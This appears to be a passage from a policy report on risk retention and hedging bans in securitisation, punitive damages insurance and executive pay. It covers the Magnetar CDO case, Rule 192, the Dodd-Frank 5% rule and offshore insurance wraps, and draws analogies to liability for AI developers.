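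Specialists customarily held the first-loss piece at the time, but no law required them to. Congress imposed a 5% retention requirement only after the crisis. The episode therefore shows how a market can lose the exposure it relies on, but it doesn't test a legal duty to keep that exposure. It does support the reasoning behind such a duty, because selling the first-loss pieces should not have made the other tranches riskier if bearing losses had no effect on care.

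Openly keeping the first-loss piece doesn't remove every incentive problem either. In *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?*, Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues (2025) studied a newer market, in securities backed by short-term loans on buildings that owners are renovating or re-letting. Sponsors keep all the riskiest tranches, about 18% of a deal on average. When a loan gets into trouble, they often buy it back at full price, which moves the loss out of the deal and onto their own books. They also have a strong incentive to delay reappraising troubled buildings, because a recorded fall in value can divert cash from their own stake to the senior investors.

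Those sponsors have borne their losses, and the senior tranches have performed well so far. But some sponsors control the servicing of the loans, which gives them considerable influence over when a loss appears in the accounts. An AI developer that kept a share of its risk and also decided what counted as an incident would have similar influence.

### Keeping the risky piece and betting against the deal

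Selling a first-loss piece reduces the holder's exposure to zero at best, but a holder that keeps it can buy enough protection to profit if the deal fails. This protection is usually a credit default swap, a contract in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a named security defaults. The buyer is "short" the security, meaning it gains from a default, and anyone who would lose from a default is "long".

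The clearest example comes from housing, not commercial property. In early 2007 J.P. Morgan's securities arm put together Squared CDO 2007-1, a $1.1bn collateralized debt obligation (CDO) whose pool consisted mostly of swaps on other CDOs. The marketing materials described the pool as selected by GSC, an independent investment adviser. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2011), the hedge fund Magnetar had played a significant part in the selection while betting against most of the pool.

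Magnetar bought $8.9m of the first-loss piece. By the time the deal closed in May 2007, it had also bought protection on $603.9m of the securities in the pool, about 68 times as much. Ignoring the fees on the swaps, a 1.5% payout on that protection would have covered the loss of the whole $8.9m. An internal Magnetar email described the first-loss stake as "basically nothing", taken "to buy some protection".

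The SEC's figures show how Magnetar's short position grew after it agreed, in late January, to buy the first-loss piece:

| Period in 2007 | Value of securities added to the pool | Amount Magnetar bet against |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January to 7 February | $436.4m | $60m (14%) |
| 8 to 23 February | $365m | $360m (99%) |
| April and May | $293.9m | $183.9m (63%) |
| Total | $1,095.3m | $603.9m (55%) |

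In February GSC sent Magnetar two lists of 12 candidates each. Magnetar chose 16 of the 24 to bet against, and GSC put only those 16 into the pool. *The Front Men of Wall Street*, a study of CDO managers, reports that Magnetar also pressed managers in its other deals to buy risky bonds, which made its bets more likely to pay. Some managers refused, and many worried about the effect on their reputations in other businesses.

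About 15 institutions, including a Lutheran non-profit and a manager of General Motors pension funds, bought $150m of the middle tranches. Squared defaulted eight months after it closed, and they lost nearly all of their investment. The SEC (2011) announced that J.P. Morgan had agreed to pay $153.6m, of which $125.87m went to those investors, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC also brought cases against GSC and the head of its team, but its announcement included no charge against Magnetar. Before the settlement, ProPublica's *SEC Investigating Deal Between JPMorgan and Hedge Fund Magnetar* had pointed out that Magnetar might not have broken any rules, because it had made no legal representations to the investors.

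J.P. Morgan's case suggests that exposure to losses does not guarantee care. Investment vehicles it administered had bought the safest tranche for $935m, and the bank and its affiliates lost about $880m on it, several times what the outside investors lost. But by March the bank also had a strong reason to finish a bad deal. It was holding much of the pool on its own books while it assembled the deal and had a $40m paper loss, and completing the sale would pass at least some of the risk to others. The SEC says that senior management pressed the team to avoid permanent losses.

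A position like Magnetar's would be worse than a full hedge in the AI example. If the developer with the $5bn retained share bought a contract that paid $10bn after an accident, the payout would exceed its loss by $5bn. Halving the 1% yearly risk would then lower its expected gain by $25m a year, so the firm would have a financial reason to refuse the precaution even if it were free. In practice, lawsuits, criminal law and the loss of its business would all give it reasons to take the precaution.

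Such a contract also needs a seller. A bank would charge a lot or refuse if it knew that the developer stood to gain from an accident and understood how much control the developer had over the risk. The Squared deal worked for Magnetar because the investors on the other side believed that an independent adviser had chosen the pool.

### Rule 192: a one-year ban on betting against a deal

Congress told the SEC in 2010 to stop firms that create asset-backed securities from betting against those securities. The agency proposed a rule in 2011, let it drop, and finally adopted Rule 192 in late 2023. The rule took effect in February 2024, and firms had until June 2025 to comply. Shortly before that deadline, SEC staff sent a financial trade body a no-action letter on the rule (Figg, 2025, *Parsing The SEC's No-Action Letter On Rule 192 Compliance*). In such letters, staff say they will not recommend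 enforcement against the conduct described.

The final rule (SEC, 2023) bars a deal's sponsor, underwriter, placement agent and initial purchaser from shorting the security, buying a credit default swap on it or doing anything economically equivalent. The ban also covers affiliates that work with those firms or have early information about the deal. It starts when a firm agrees to take part and ends one year after the first sale closes.

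The rule has three main exceptions:

- **Hedging.** A firm may reduce risks it already holds, if it meets certain conditions.
- **Liquidity commitments.** A firm may honour promises to provide funds or buy securities so that investors can sell.
- **Market-making.** A dealer may take positions in the ordinary course of buying from and selling to customers.

A trade that fits an exception still breaks the rule if it is part of a scheme to evade the ban. The rule does not cover securities from a foreign issuer if the sale complies with the SEC's regulations for offshore offerings.

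Rule 192 might not cover a hedge fund that acted as Magnetar did. The SEC's draft would have treated anyone who directed what went into the pool as a sponsor, whether or not a contract gave them that power. The SEC dropped that provision and also excluded investors who only use their contractual rights as holders of a long position. A hedge fund that influenced the pool through emails and informal negotiation could therefore argue that it was never a sponsor. The rule would cover the bank that arranged the deal, but J.P. Morgan, which arranged Squared, was not the party betting against it.

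One year is a reasonable period for a deal like Squared, which failed in eight months. It is short for ten-year mortgages, and would be short for an AI model with a dangerous flaw that took longer to appear. A similar rule for AI would also have to define when the year begins, because developers keep changing models after release.

Rule 192 also does not prohibit the behaviour that Ashcraft and colleagues studied. A seller who passes a first-loss piece to a CDO gains nothing if the loans later fail, so the sale is not a bet against the deal. A sponsor could therefore comply with the rule and have no exposure. It took a separate rule to make sponsors keep a stake and to stop them from hedging it away.

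## The American five per cent rule: a ban on hedging and what it achieved

The five per cent rule comes from section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Sponsors of securitisations must keep at least 5% of the credit risk (the risk that borrowers will not repay) in their deals, and they may not hedge that share. Six federal agencies worked out the details in the SEC's *Credit Risk Retention* (2014). The rule took effect in December 2015 for securities backed by home loans and a year later for all others.

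The rule has some large exemptions. A sponsor does not have to keep any of the credit risk if the pool consists only of home loans that meet certain standards. The rule also exempts deals that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantee, because these two government-controlled mortgage companies already bear the credit risk. Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, puts guaranteed deals at roughly 60% of the commercial mortgage market.

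### Three ways to keep 5%

A sponsor can keep a vertical slice, which is 5% of every tranche, or a horizontal slice, which is a first-loss piece worth 5% of the whole deal. It can also combine the two, for example by keeping a 3% vertical slice and a 2% horizontal one.

The rule measures a horizontal slice by its market value. Investors pay only about half the face value for a first-loss piece, because they expect to lose some of it. So a horizontal slice of the $1bn pool from the previous section would need a face value of roughly $100m, twice that of the first-loss piece in that example. The holder of the horizontal slice would bear all of the first $100m of losses, while the holder of a vertical slice would bear only 5% of them.

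In commercial mortgage deals, the sponsor may sell the horizontal slice to one or two specialist buyers. These buyers must review every loan, have enough money to absorb the losses and hold the slice for at least five years. The rule keeps the old B-piece system but stops buyers from selling straight away, as many did before 2008. The regulators reasoned that five years is long enough for bad lending to show, so a buyer who had chosen poor loans would get a low price when selling the slice.

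Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019), in *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation*, examined 206 commercial mortgage deals from January 2017 to September 2018. Sponsors used a horizontal slice in 98 of them, a vertical slice in 89 and a mixture in 19. They always sold the horizontal slices to outsiders, so in almost half the deals the sponsor kept none of the required stake. Flynn and colleagues argue that these sponsors still had a reason to choose good loans, because a well-informed buyer would pay less for a slice of a bad pool.

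### What the ban forbids

*Transfer of Risk Retention*, in the government's online collection of federal regulations (the eCFR), contains the wording of the ban. Under the five per cent rule, a sponsor might have to keep a $50m vertical slice of a $1bn deal.

The sponsor may not sell the slice, but it may transfer it to a majority-owned affiliate, which must then obey the same restrictions. The sponsor may also pass some of the slice to a lender that made some of the loans. That lender must take at least a fifth of the required stake, but its share of the stake can't exceed its share of the loans in the pool. The sponsor must name the lender to investors, monitor whether it follows the rules, and tell investors if it doesn't.

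The central clause prohibits the sponsor and its affiliates from taking any position if payments on it are "materially related" to the credit risk of the retained securities or of particular loans in the pool, and if the position reduces the sponsor's exposure to that risk "in any way". A credit default swap on the retained securities meets both conditions, and so does an insurance policy on the largest loan. A bet that the loans will do well meets only the first, so the sponsor may make it.

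The clause gives no numerical test for "materially". For example, if the pool consisted of loans on Chicago offices, the sponsor might bet against the shares of a company that owned similar offices nearby. Lawyers could probably argue either way about whether the ban covered that bet.

The entity that owns the loans may not hedge on the sponsor's behalf either. Otherwise the sponsor could keep its slice and have the entity buy protection against losses on it.

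The rule also bans non-recourse borrowing against the slice, a less obvious way to avoid the risk. Suppose the sponsor borrowed $45m against its $50m slice, and the lender could claim only the slice. If the slice became worthless, the sponsor would hand it over and lose only $5m. The rule therefore allows the sponsor to pledge the slice only if the lender has full recourse, so that the sponsor would still owe the $45m.

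However, the rule requires only that the lender have full recourse to the company that borrows. If that company is an affiliate that owns nothing but the five per cent slice, full recourse gives the lender nothing else to claim. The affiliate then resembles the hazardous subsidiary with too few assets to pay its victims.

The bans on selling and hedging eventually expire. For most deals, they last until the latest of three dates:

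- two years after the deal closes
- when the unpaid balance of the loans has fallen to 33% of its original level
- when the unpaid balance of the securities has fallen to 33% of its original level.

For pools of home loans, the bans last for five years or until the loan balance falls to 25%, whichever is later, but never for more than seven years.

A pool of ten-year commercial mortgages that repay most of their principal at the end could remain under the bans for nearly ten years. Rule 192, by contrast, bans bets against a deal for only one year. Tying the expiry date to the unpaid balance keeps the sponsor exposed while large losses are still possible. An AI model has no unpaid balance to track, so a similar rule for developers would need some other sign that the danger had passed, such as the developer withdrawing the model.

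### What an index hedge can offset

The rule lets a sponsor hedge against changes in interest rates and exchange rates, which do not depend on how well it chose the loans. The sponsor may also buy protection on an index of many securities, even if its own are among them. No single class of securities from the deal may make up more than 10% of the index by value, and all classes from all the deals in which the sponsor must keep a stake may together make up no more than 20%.

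Suppose the sponsor buys $50m of protection on an index to match its $50m slice. Ignoring fees, the hedge would work like this:

| What happens | Loss on the slice | Fall in the index | Hedge pays | Sponsor's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every security in the index loses 20% | $10m | 20% | $10m | Nothing |
| Only the sponsor's securities lose 20%, and they are 10% of the index | $10m | 2% | $1m | $9m |
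| Only the sponsor's securities lose 20%, and they are 20% of the index | $10m | 4% | $2m | $8m |

The hedge covers all of the loss from a general slump but at most a fifth of the loss from the sponsor's own bad loans. This is sensible because no sponsor can prevent a slump, so protection against one does little harm to its incentives. The sponsor still bears most of the loss from its own mistakes.

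The rule's weakness is that it limits what is in the index but not how much protection the sponsor buys. Suppose a sponsor holds a $50m slice of its own deal, and its securities make up 10% of the index. If they alone lost 20%, $500m of protection on the index would pay $10m, covering the sponsor's whole loss. At a fee of 1% a year, that protection would cost $5m a year, but the sponsor could recover most of the fee by selling protection on everything else in the index. Together the two trades would amount to a swap on its own deal, and a regulator might well treat them as such.

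An index exception would work less well for AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a leading developer could easily make up more than 20% of an index of its industry. A catastrophe at one developer could also bring down the shares of all the others, because governments might restrict the whole industry. Even an index in which the developer counted for only 10% might then fall steeply, and a permitted hedge would pay the developer for an accident it had caused.

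### How the managers of corporate loan pools escaped

A collateralised loan obligation (CLO) is a securitisation of usually 100 to 250 large loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. In an open-market CLO, a manager raises money from investors and tells a separate legal entity which loans to buy. The manager earns fees that depend partly on how the loans perform, but never owns the loans.

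The regulators treated these managers as sponsors anyway. In the Federal Register (2014), they argued that a manager with sole authority to choose the loans is in the best position to judge their risk. They also warned that leaving managers out would allow "easy evasion", because a bank could hire a manager to "select" loans that the bank had already approved.

Under the rule, the manager of a $500m CLO would need to hold a $25m stake, but most managers had little capital of their own. *U.S. Risk Retention Final Rule*, a memo by the law firm Dechert, describes two ways to fund the stake with outside money.

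The manager could create a majority-owned affiliate to hold the stake and sell shares in it to outside investors. Despite the name, the manager did not always need to own most of the affiliate, because the rule also accepted a controlling financial interest under accounting standards. Dechert expected most accounting firms to want the manager to control the affiliate's main decisions and own at least 10% to 20% of its equity. A manager with 10% would put up $2.5m of the $25m, so it would bear 0.5% of the deal's risk instead of 5%. If the affiliate also borrowed, the manager would put up even less.

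Some people in the market suggested that selling shares in the affiliate was itself a forbidden hedge. Dechert disagreed, because the shares pay the manager nothing when the loans lose money and the regulators had deliberately allowed affiliates with outside owners. That seems a fair reading of the rule, but the sale still cuts the manager's net exposure by 90%, just as hedging 90% of the stake would.

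The alternative was a capitalised manager vehicle, a new company that would both manage the CLOs and hold the stakes. Outside investors would fund it and share in its management fees. It could hire its staff from the original manager under a contract, in which case Dechert advised giving it a mostly independent board that could end the contract. Dechert thought a well-designed vehicle would very likely satisfy both the letter and the spirit of the rule.

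That view has some merit, because people who invest in such a company know they are taking on the risk and can study the manager's record first. Investors in the safer tranches before 2008 did not know that the B-piece buyer had sold. If outside owners demand better terms from a careless manager, passing on the loss costs that manager more, so some incentive for care remains.

In 2018 the managers of open-market CLOs escaped the requirement. Their trade association had sued, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in *The Loan Syndications and Trading Association v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that section 941 did not apply to them. The section requires firms that "transfer" loans to "retain" part of the risk. The court reasoned that a manager that never owns the loans has nothing to transfer or retain, so the regulators were in effect requiring managers to obtain risk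 they had never held.

The court was not very worried about evasion. If a bank owns the loans and approves a hired manager's choices in advance, it is indirectly transferring the loans, so the rule still applies to the bank. The court also doubted that open-market CLOs needed the rule, since managers' pay already depended on performance. At most six CLOs defaulted in the financial crisis, and all six later recovered, while 435 CDOs backed by other securities defaulted.

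The regulators had estimated that the rule might drive out managers with poor access to capital, cutting the money raised through CLOs by 37%. *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) cites a forecast that the market could shrink by 60% to 90%, but also cites commentators who considered such fears unfounded because CLO volume had risen significantly in 2017.

The ruling freed the managers of a roughly $500bn market from the five per cent rule without any of them having to buy a hedge. An AI law could have a similar gap. If it required whoever trains a model to keep a share of the risk, a company that ran a model trained by someone else could argue that it did not have to keep any.

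### Safer loans at a higher price

Where the rule applied, it seems to have made loans safer. Furfine compared 12,836 commercial mortgages in ordinary deals with 49,319 in guaranteed deals, all securitised between January 2014 and March 2018. The rule applied only to the ordinary deals. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If so, any extra change in the ordinary deals after the rule took effect was probably due to the rule.

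After the rule took effect, lenders in the ordinary deals lent about 3.6 percentage points less of a building's value than expected from the comparison group, or about $360,000 less on a $10m building. The buildings' income also covered the loan payments by a wider margin. But borrowers paid interest rates about 0.47 percentage points higher, or $47,000 more a year on a $10m loan.

These loans were also nearly 5 percentage points less likely to be in trouble by June 2018 than similar loans outside the rule, even after Furfine adjusted for the interest rate, the size of the loan relative to the building and the income margin. So the lenders may also have been more careful in ways that the standard ratios don't capture. Furfine calls this result preliminary because many of the loans were very young. Only 4.6% of the sample had any recorded problem, and about 80% of those borrowers were on a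 watchlist but still paying on time.

The two groups may be too different to compare, since apartment buildings backed 87% of the guaranteed loans but only 21% of the others. Furfine repeated the comparison using only apartment loans and again found higher interest rates and lower loan-to-value ratios, though the ratios fell only when the lender was also a sponsor of the deal. This supports the idea that the stake caused the change, because lenders that were not sponsors did not have to keep one.

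Other results fit the theory less well. A horizontal slice gives its holder much more reason to prevent losses than a vertical one, but in the full sample Furfine found no clear difference in lending standards between the two kinds of deal. The comparison covered only 63 deals, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The stakes were larger under the new rule than the market had chosen before it. B-pieces averaged 3.4% of a deal's face value between 2004 and 2007, and 10.3% in horizontal deals under the rule. Issuers kept exactly the minimum in every deal for which Flynn and colleagues could get the figure. That minimum was quite demanding, since it exceeded the losses recorded by the end of 2017 on ordinary multi-loan deals from every year between 2000 and 2016 except 2008.

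Investors can learn less about a deal from a stake of uniform size. Before the crisis, riskier pools tended to have larger B-pieces, but under the rule the horizontal slices are nearly all the same size. Investors may now look at the form of the stake instead. Flynn and colleagues found that securities from horizontal deals paid 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points less than those from other deals, which suggests that investors considered them safer.

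### European lenders worked harder on the loans they kept a stake in

The most direct evidence about care comes from Europe, which introduced its own 5% rule in 2011. Hibbeln and Osterkamp (2020), in *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior*, studied 2.4 million home loans in 156 securitisations. Every lender in the study had issued some deals in which it kept at least 5% and others in which it did not, because some deals came before the rule and lenders could still sell to investors outside the EU without keeping a stake. They could therefore compare how the same lender treated similar loans at the same time.

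Lenders that had kept a stake in a deal were about three times as likely to update a borrower's credit rating or revalue the home. Their loans were 58% less likely to become non-performing, meaning that the borrower had fallen seriously behind on payments. Borrowers who did get into trouble were 40% more likely to recover. The stake reduced losses on an average deal by around €1.75m a year.

Hibbeln and Osterkamp found no sign in the recorded features of the loans that lenders had put their better loans into the deals where they kept a stake. A further statistical test designed to isolate the effect of the stake supported their conclusion. The loans could still have differed in unrecorded ways, especially since many of the deals without a stake date from 2009 and 2010. But better loans alone would not explain why lenders revalued homes more often.

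The 5% stake probably had so much effect because the lenders' precautions were cheap. A lender with a vertical slice would keep only about €87,500 of the €1.75m annual saving, but that could pay for a lot of updated valuations. A lender with a first-loss piece would keep most of the saving. In the running AI example, a 5% share did almost nothing because it was worth only $25m a year in prevented losses, while the precaution cost $300m.

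### A possible side effect on banks

*Mandatory Retention Rules and Bank Risk* (Cheng, 2023), a Bank of Canada working paper, explains why retention may also encourage a bank to take more risk. A bank that sells nearly all its loans has a reason to choose safe ones, because investors pay more for them. A bank that must keep more of its loans has a stronger reason to monitor borrowers, but it may also be tempted to gamble, because its shareholders keep the gains if risky loans pay off, while its creditors bear part of the loss if the bank fails.

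To test this, Cheng compared banks that securitised home loans, which the American rule covered a year before other assets, with 12 banks that securitised only other assets. The first group's risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily, rose by about 2 percentage points relative to total assets. In a second comparison, with banks that sold mortgages but did not securitise them, the share of seriously overdue or written-off loans fell by about 0.3 points.

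In Cheng's model, more monitoring and more gambling occur together only when the required stake is too large, so Cheng concludes that 5% is too high. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because most of the estimates of increased risk are significant only at the 10% level and the conclusion depends on the model being right. The rule also exempts pools made up entirely of qualifying home loans, so some of these banks may not have had to keep any stake. The fall in bad loans, however, agrees with what Furfine and the European study found.

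### Sponsors that kept 18% and delayed the bad news

Problems can arise even when sponsors keep far more than 5%, as in the commercial property CLOs that Broxterman and colleagues studied. These sponsors make the loans themselves, so the 2018 ruling on open-market CLOs does not exempt them from the rule. They keep 18%, mainly for tax reasons. Their usual legal structure lets them replace and renegotiate loans without an extra layer of tax only if they keep every tranche rated below investment grade.

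The study covers 198 deals worth $143bn. By 2024, borrowers were behind on 8% of the loans in deals whose managers could replace loans, and on 13% of the loans in other deals. Yet rating agencies downgraded only 30 of 1,170 bonds between March 2020 and August 2025. The first-loss pieces of completed deals earned an average of 23.6% a year.

Buyouts explain part of this contrast. Suppose a borrower defaults on a $40m loan and the building is now worth $30m. If the loan stays in the pool, the sponsor's first-loss piece absorbs the $10m loss. If the sponsor buys the loan out of the pool for $40m, the pool loses nothing, but the sponsor still loses $10m because the loan it now owns is worth only $30m.

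So a buyout doesn't reduce the sponsor's net exposure. It mainly distorts the reported results, because the 23.6% return leaves out losses the sponsor took elsewhere. A buyout can even increase the sponsor's losses, if earlier defaults have already used up its stake and the senior investors would otherwise have borne the loss.

The sponsor might pass on some of the risk by borrowing to pay for the buyout. Broxterman and colleagues cite an estimate that lenders typically finance 50% to 75% of the cost of buying a troubled loan. The federal ban on non-recourse borrowing applies to the securities that a sponsor must keep, not to loans it has bought back. If the lender could claim only the troubled loan, it would bear part of any further fall in value.

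Delaying the recognition of losses can do more to shift them. Sponsors put off reappraisals to avoid failing a test that compares the pool's recorded value with the debt owed to outside investors. If the ratio falls below a threshold, commonly 1.20, interest due to the sponsor goes to the senior investors instead.

In one $1.66bn deal by the property lender Arbor, 42 of the 59 loans had modified terms by June 2025, but there had been only five appraisal reductions, totalling $18.5m. Broxterman and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.21, barely enough to pass. They estimate that reappraising all the modified loans could cut the pool's recorded value by $277m and lower the ratio to about 1.02.

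The sponsor keeps collecting interest as long as the deal passes the test. If the deal later collapses, the senior investors may never recover that money, so the delay has reduced the sponsor's net exposure without any sale or hedge. But the Arbor calculation is only a rough estimate, and the two safest classes of securities in completed deals have lost nothing.

Some of these sponsors also own the servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle troubled loans. In actively managed deals where the sponsor owned the servicer, loans defaulted at about a fifth of the rate in deals with independent servicers, and the servicers changed the terms of about 40% more loans. Buyouts were more common only in deals that already had many troubled loans. Broxterman and colleagues recommend giving an independent adviser or committee more power to block transactions in which the sponsor has a conflict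 of interest.

### Did sponsors hedge anyway?

None of these studies reports a sponsor hedging the stake that the rule made it keep, but they weren't designed to detect hedges. The researchers used prospectuses, loan records, payments to investors and banks' balance sheets. A prospectus can show the size of the stake when the deal closes, but not contracts that the sponsor or its affiliates sign a year later.

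Even someone with access to a large bank's contracts would struggle to decide which were materially related to one $50m slice. In some markets, researchers can't see the stake itself. Broxterman and colleagues point out that studies of home-loan securities have had to guess at it from whether the sponsor was affiliated with the lender or servicer.

The best evidence against widespread full hedging is that the loans improved. A sponsor that had hedged its whole stake at a fixed price would have had no financial reason to choose better loans. Partial hedging is harder to rule out, since a sponsor that had hedged half its stake would still have had some reason to choose loans carefully.

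Sponsors also tried to avoid the rule by securitising loans sooner. In the first half of 2016, the median commercial mortgage in an ordinary deal went into a securitisation three and a half months after the lender made it. In the six months before the rule took effect, that fell to just over two months. This shows that sponsors found the requirement costly, but not that they couldn't hedge, because even a hedged stake ties up capital.

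It is also hard to say how much the hedging ban contributed, because the American rule introduced the ban and the required stake together. The main reason to think the ban matters is that, before 2008, deals did worse after the holders of first-loss pieces sold those pieces.

An AI developer would probably find it harder than a bank to hide a full hedge. A bank can hide a $50m swap among thousands of others, but few firms could sell a contract that paid $5bn after an AI catastrophe, and they would want to know a lot about the buyer. Regulators would have more trouble spotting a collection of smaller positions, such as bets against the shares of the developer's suppliers and rivals.

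## Punitive damages, executive pay and bank fines: bans on insuring a penalty

The five per cent rule stops a sponsor from hedging a risk that it must keep. Other American rules try to stop wrongdoers from getting someone else to pay their penalties. Some forbid anyone else to pay, while others forbid only the wrongdoer's employer from paying.

### Why some states forbid insuring punitive damages

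Ordinary damages compensate a victim. A driver who injures a pedestrian, causing $500 in medical bills and $500 in lost wages, owes $1,000. Punitive damages are an extra sum awarded to punish the defendant.

Punitive damages can also improve deterrence. *Reconsidering Insurance for Punitive Damages* (Baker, 1998) explains that compensation alone may deter too little when wrongdoers often escape liability. In the running example, even a developer that could pay any award would skip the precaution if victims could trace the harm to the developer only half the time. If courts added $40bn in punitive damages whenever victims did trace the harm, the developer's expected loss in an accident would rise from $50bn to $70bn, and it would take the precaution. A flat-premium policy that paid the $40bn would undo this effect.

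New York's highest court has reasoned similarly. *ELANY Bulletin Highlights Regulatory Risk for Insurers and Brokers* (Auslander, St. Jeanos and Kellett, 2015) summarises the court's view that insurance would defeat the two purposes of punitive damages, punishing the offender and deterring others.

At least 20 states forbid insurance for punitive damages over a company's own conduct, according to *A Review of the U.S. Punitive Damages Liability Landscape* (Porter, 2017). Many of them allow it when the company is liable only for what an employee did. About 23 states generally allow insurance in both cases. The restrictive states, which include New York, California, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Florida, produced about 56% of American output in 2010.

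Porter also calculates that restrictive states accounted for 93% of the punitive damages in a 2001 study of 45 large counties. That figure is less informative than it looks because it leaves out Texas, where the law is unsettled and courts awarded almost half of the money in the study. Two counties, Dade in Florida and Philadelphia, also account for 86% of the restrictive states' total. Porter is a lawyer for Chubb Bermuda, which sells insurance to companies worried about these bans.

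### Offshore wraps and most-favourable-law clauses

Chubb Bermuda sells a punitive damages wrap, a separate policy that a company buys outside the United States to accompany its American one. RT Specialty's *Navigate the maze of punitive damages insurance options*, a guide from an insurance broker, dates wraps to the mid-1980s. The wrap pays the punitive damages if the American policy covers the accident but state law stops the American insurer from paying them. Bermuda law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration in Bermuda, so an American court may never rule on it.

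The American policy and the wrap usually share a limit, so whatever the American insurer pays reduces what the wrap can pay. If a company has a $50m wrap and a jury awards $30m in compensation and $60m in punitive damages, the American insurer pays the $30m, the wrap pays $20m of the punitive damages, and the company pays the other $40m.

A most-favourable-law clause is a cheaper alternative, because the company adds it to its American policy. If the state where the case arises forbids the cover, the clause lets the company and its insurer choose the law of another state connected to the case, such as the one where the harmful acts occurred, where the company has its main office or where it is incorporated. OpenAI and Anthropic have their main offices in California, which forbids the cover, but are incorporated in Delaware, which is not on Porter's list of restrictive states. *Punitive Damages,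 Extra Contractual Obligations, and Losses In Excess Of Policy Limits* (2023), a guide from the reinsurer TransRe, describes the clause as "intended to circumvent state prohibitions".

Both products are still on sale, but it is hard to tell how many companies buy them, because policies and arbitrations are usually private and most public information comes from sellers. Price Forbes' *Q3 2025 State of the Market* (October 2025), a broker's newsletter, promoted wraps by citing a $200m verdict against an electric car manufacturer in a state that bans domestic cover.

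Chubb advertises wraps of up to $50m, about 0.1% of the $40bn punitive award in the example. A wrap is therefore less likely to weaken deterrence of an AI catastrophe than of ordinary misconduct, including the near misses for which some scholars want courts to award punitive damages against AI developers.

### Would the cover hold up in court?

New York has acted against both products. In 2008 its insurance regulator said that brokers licensed in the state may not arrange punitive damages cover for New York risks, or hire someone else to do it. In 2015 the regulator also rejected most-favourable-law clauses. The industry body that processes policies from insurers not licensed in New York then warned that it would suspend any policy containing such a clause and report it to the regulator.

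New York courts have refused to enforce insurance for punitive damages even when the award came from another state. *Out-of-State Punitive Damages Award Precluded from Coverage under New York Law* (2012), a law firm's newsletter, describes a case in which a Florida jury ordered an accounting firm to pay $55m in punitive damages and a New York court ruled that the firm's insurance did not cover them.

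Courts often respect a policy's choice of law. Simpson Thacher's *New York Court Holds That Policy's Choice of Law Clause Is Not Invalidated by Texas Insurance Statute* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a federal court in New York applied such a clause against a Texas property owner with storm damage. But that clause chose New York law, and nobody was using it to escape a ban. Porter expects most-favourable-law clauses to fail because enforcing them would nullify the ban. He has a commercial reason to think so, since these clauses compete with wraps, but his argument is sound.

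Wraps are probably safer, though not certain to work. Van Patten (2018) warns in *How Insurers Try To Limit Coverage For Punitive Damages* that a state court might refuse to send a dispute to Bermuda if the case had no other connection with the island.

These legal doubts matter only if the insurer refuses to pay. In the New York high court cases that Auslander and colleagues cite, the insurer itself argued that its cover was illegal. If an insurer pays to keep its customer, there may be no lawsuit in which a judge could object. Baker points out that courts can do especially little about settlements, in which the parties need not call any of the money punitive.

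A wrap can help a company settle. Van Patten explains that an insurer facing a large punitive award has a strong incentive to settle the case itself instead of demanding that the company contribute.

Baker doubts that the bans are needed for deterrence, because insurers already avoid the worst risks. Standard policies exclude harm that the policyholder intended. Ordinary car insurers turn away people with drunk-driving convictions, who may then be able to buy only policies that pay $25,000 or less per accident.

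This argument is weaker for a large AI company. Baker concedes that big companies can buy hundreds of millions of dollars of cover. Excluding intended harm also leaves reckless conduct insured, and a developer that released a model despite warnings could more plausibly be accused of recklessness than of intending harm. Insurers can still charge more for recklessness or exclude it, but only if they can recognise it.

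### How executives hedge their shares

Companies pay executives in shares so that they lose money when the company does. An executive can undo much of this without selling.

An early method was the equity swap, in which the executive trades the gains and losses on shares for some other return. In 1994 Lorne Weil, chief executive of the gaming company Autotote, swapped the gains and losses on 500,000 shares, worth $13.4m, for a return from Bankers Trust based on a standard interest rate. The shares then dropped 20%, which would otherwise have cost him about $2.7m.

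Congress made swaps less attractive in 1997 by taxing them as sales, and many executives turned to collars. An executive who owns a million shares priced at $100 might buy the right to sell them at $90 and pay for it by giving a bank the right to buy them at $140. The collar costs her nothing up front, and she keeps her votes and dividends.

| Share price when the collar ends | Value of her shares without the collar | Value with the collar |
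|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nothing | $90m |
| $80 | $80m | $90m |
| $120 | $120m | $120m |
| $200 | $200m | $140m |

If an accident destroys the company, she loses $10m instead of $100m.

In a prepaid variable forward, the executive gets cash now, typically 80% to 90% of the shares' value, and promises to deliver shares in a few years. The number she delivers depends on the price then. If the price has fallen below the agreed floor, usually about the price on the day of the deal, she delivers all the shares but keeps the cash. If it has risen, she delivers fewer and keeps part of the gain.

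### Evidence that insiders hedged before bad news

Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon's *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (2001) found that collars and swaps mostly involved senior insiders and reduced their effective ownership by about 25% on average. A larger study, Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy's *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments* (2009), covered 2,010 hedges between 1996 and 2006 by 1,181 executives, directors and large shareholders at 911 companies. Insiders who used collars, swaps or forwards hedged about 30% of their holdings.

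The median collar protected its owner from losses beyond a 10% fall in the price and let the owner keep gains up to a 41% rise, so the collar in the example is fairly typical.

The timing of the hedges was suspicious. In the 250 trading days after an insider bought a collar, the company's shares did 22% worse on average than those of similar companies, and 8% worse after a forward. Companies whose insiders used either method were also more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to correct their published earnings.

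The shares had beaten those of similar companies by 40% in the year before the collars, so some of the later fall could have been an ordinary reversal. Insiders also used exchange funds, in which executives from different companies pool their shares to spread risk. Shares in those companies had beaten similar ones by 37% beforehand, but did 11% better afterwards. An exchange fund can take months to set up, so it is a poor way to act on inside information. *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2015), the published version of the research, concludes that insiders seemed to time collars and forwards strategically, but used exchange funds mainly to diversify.

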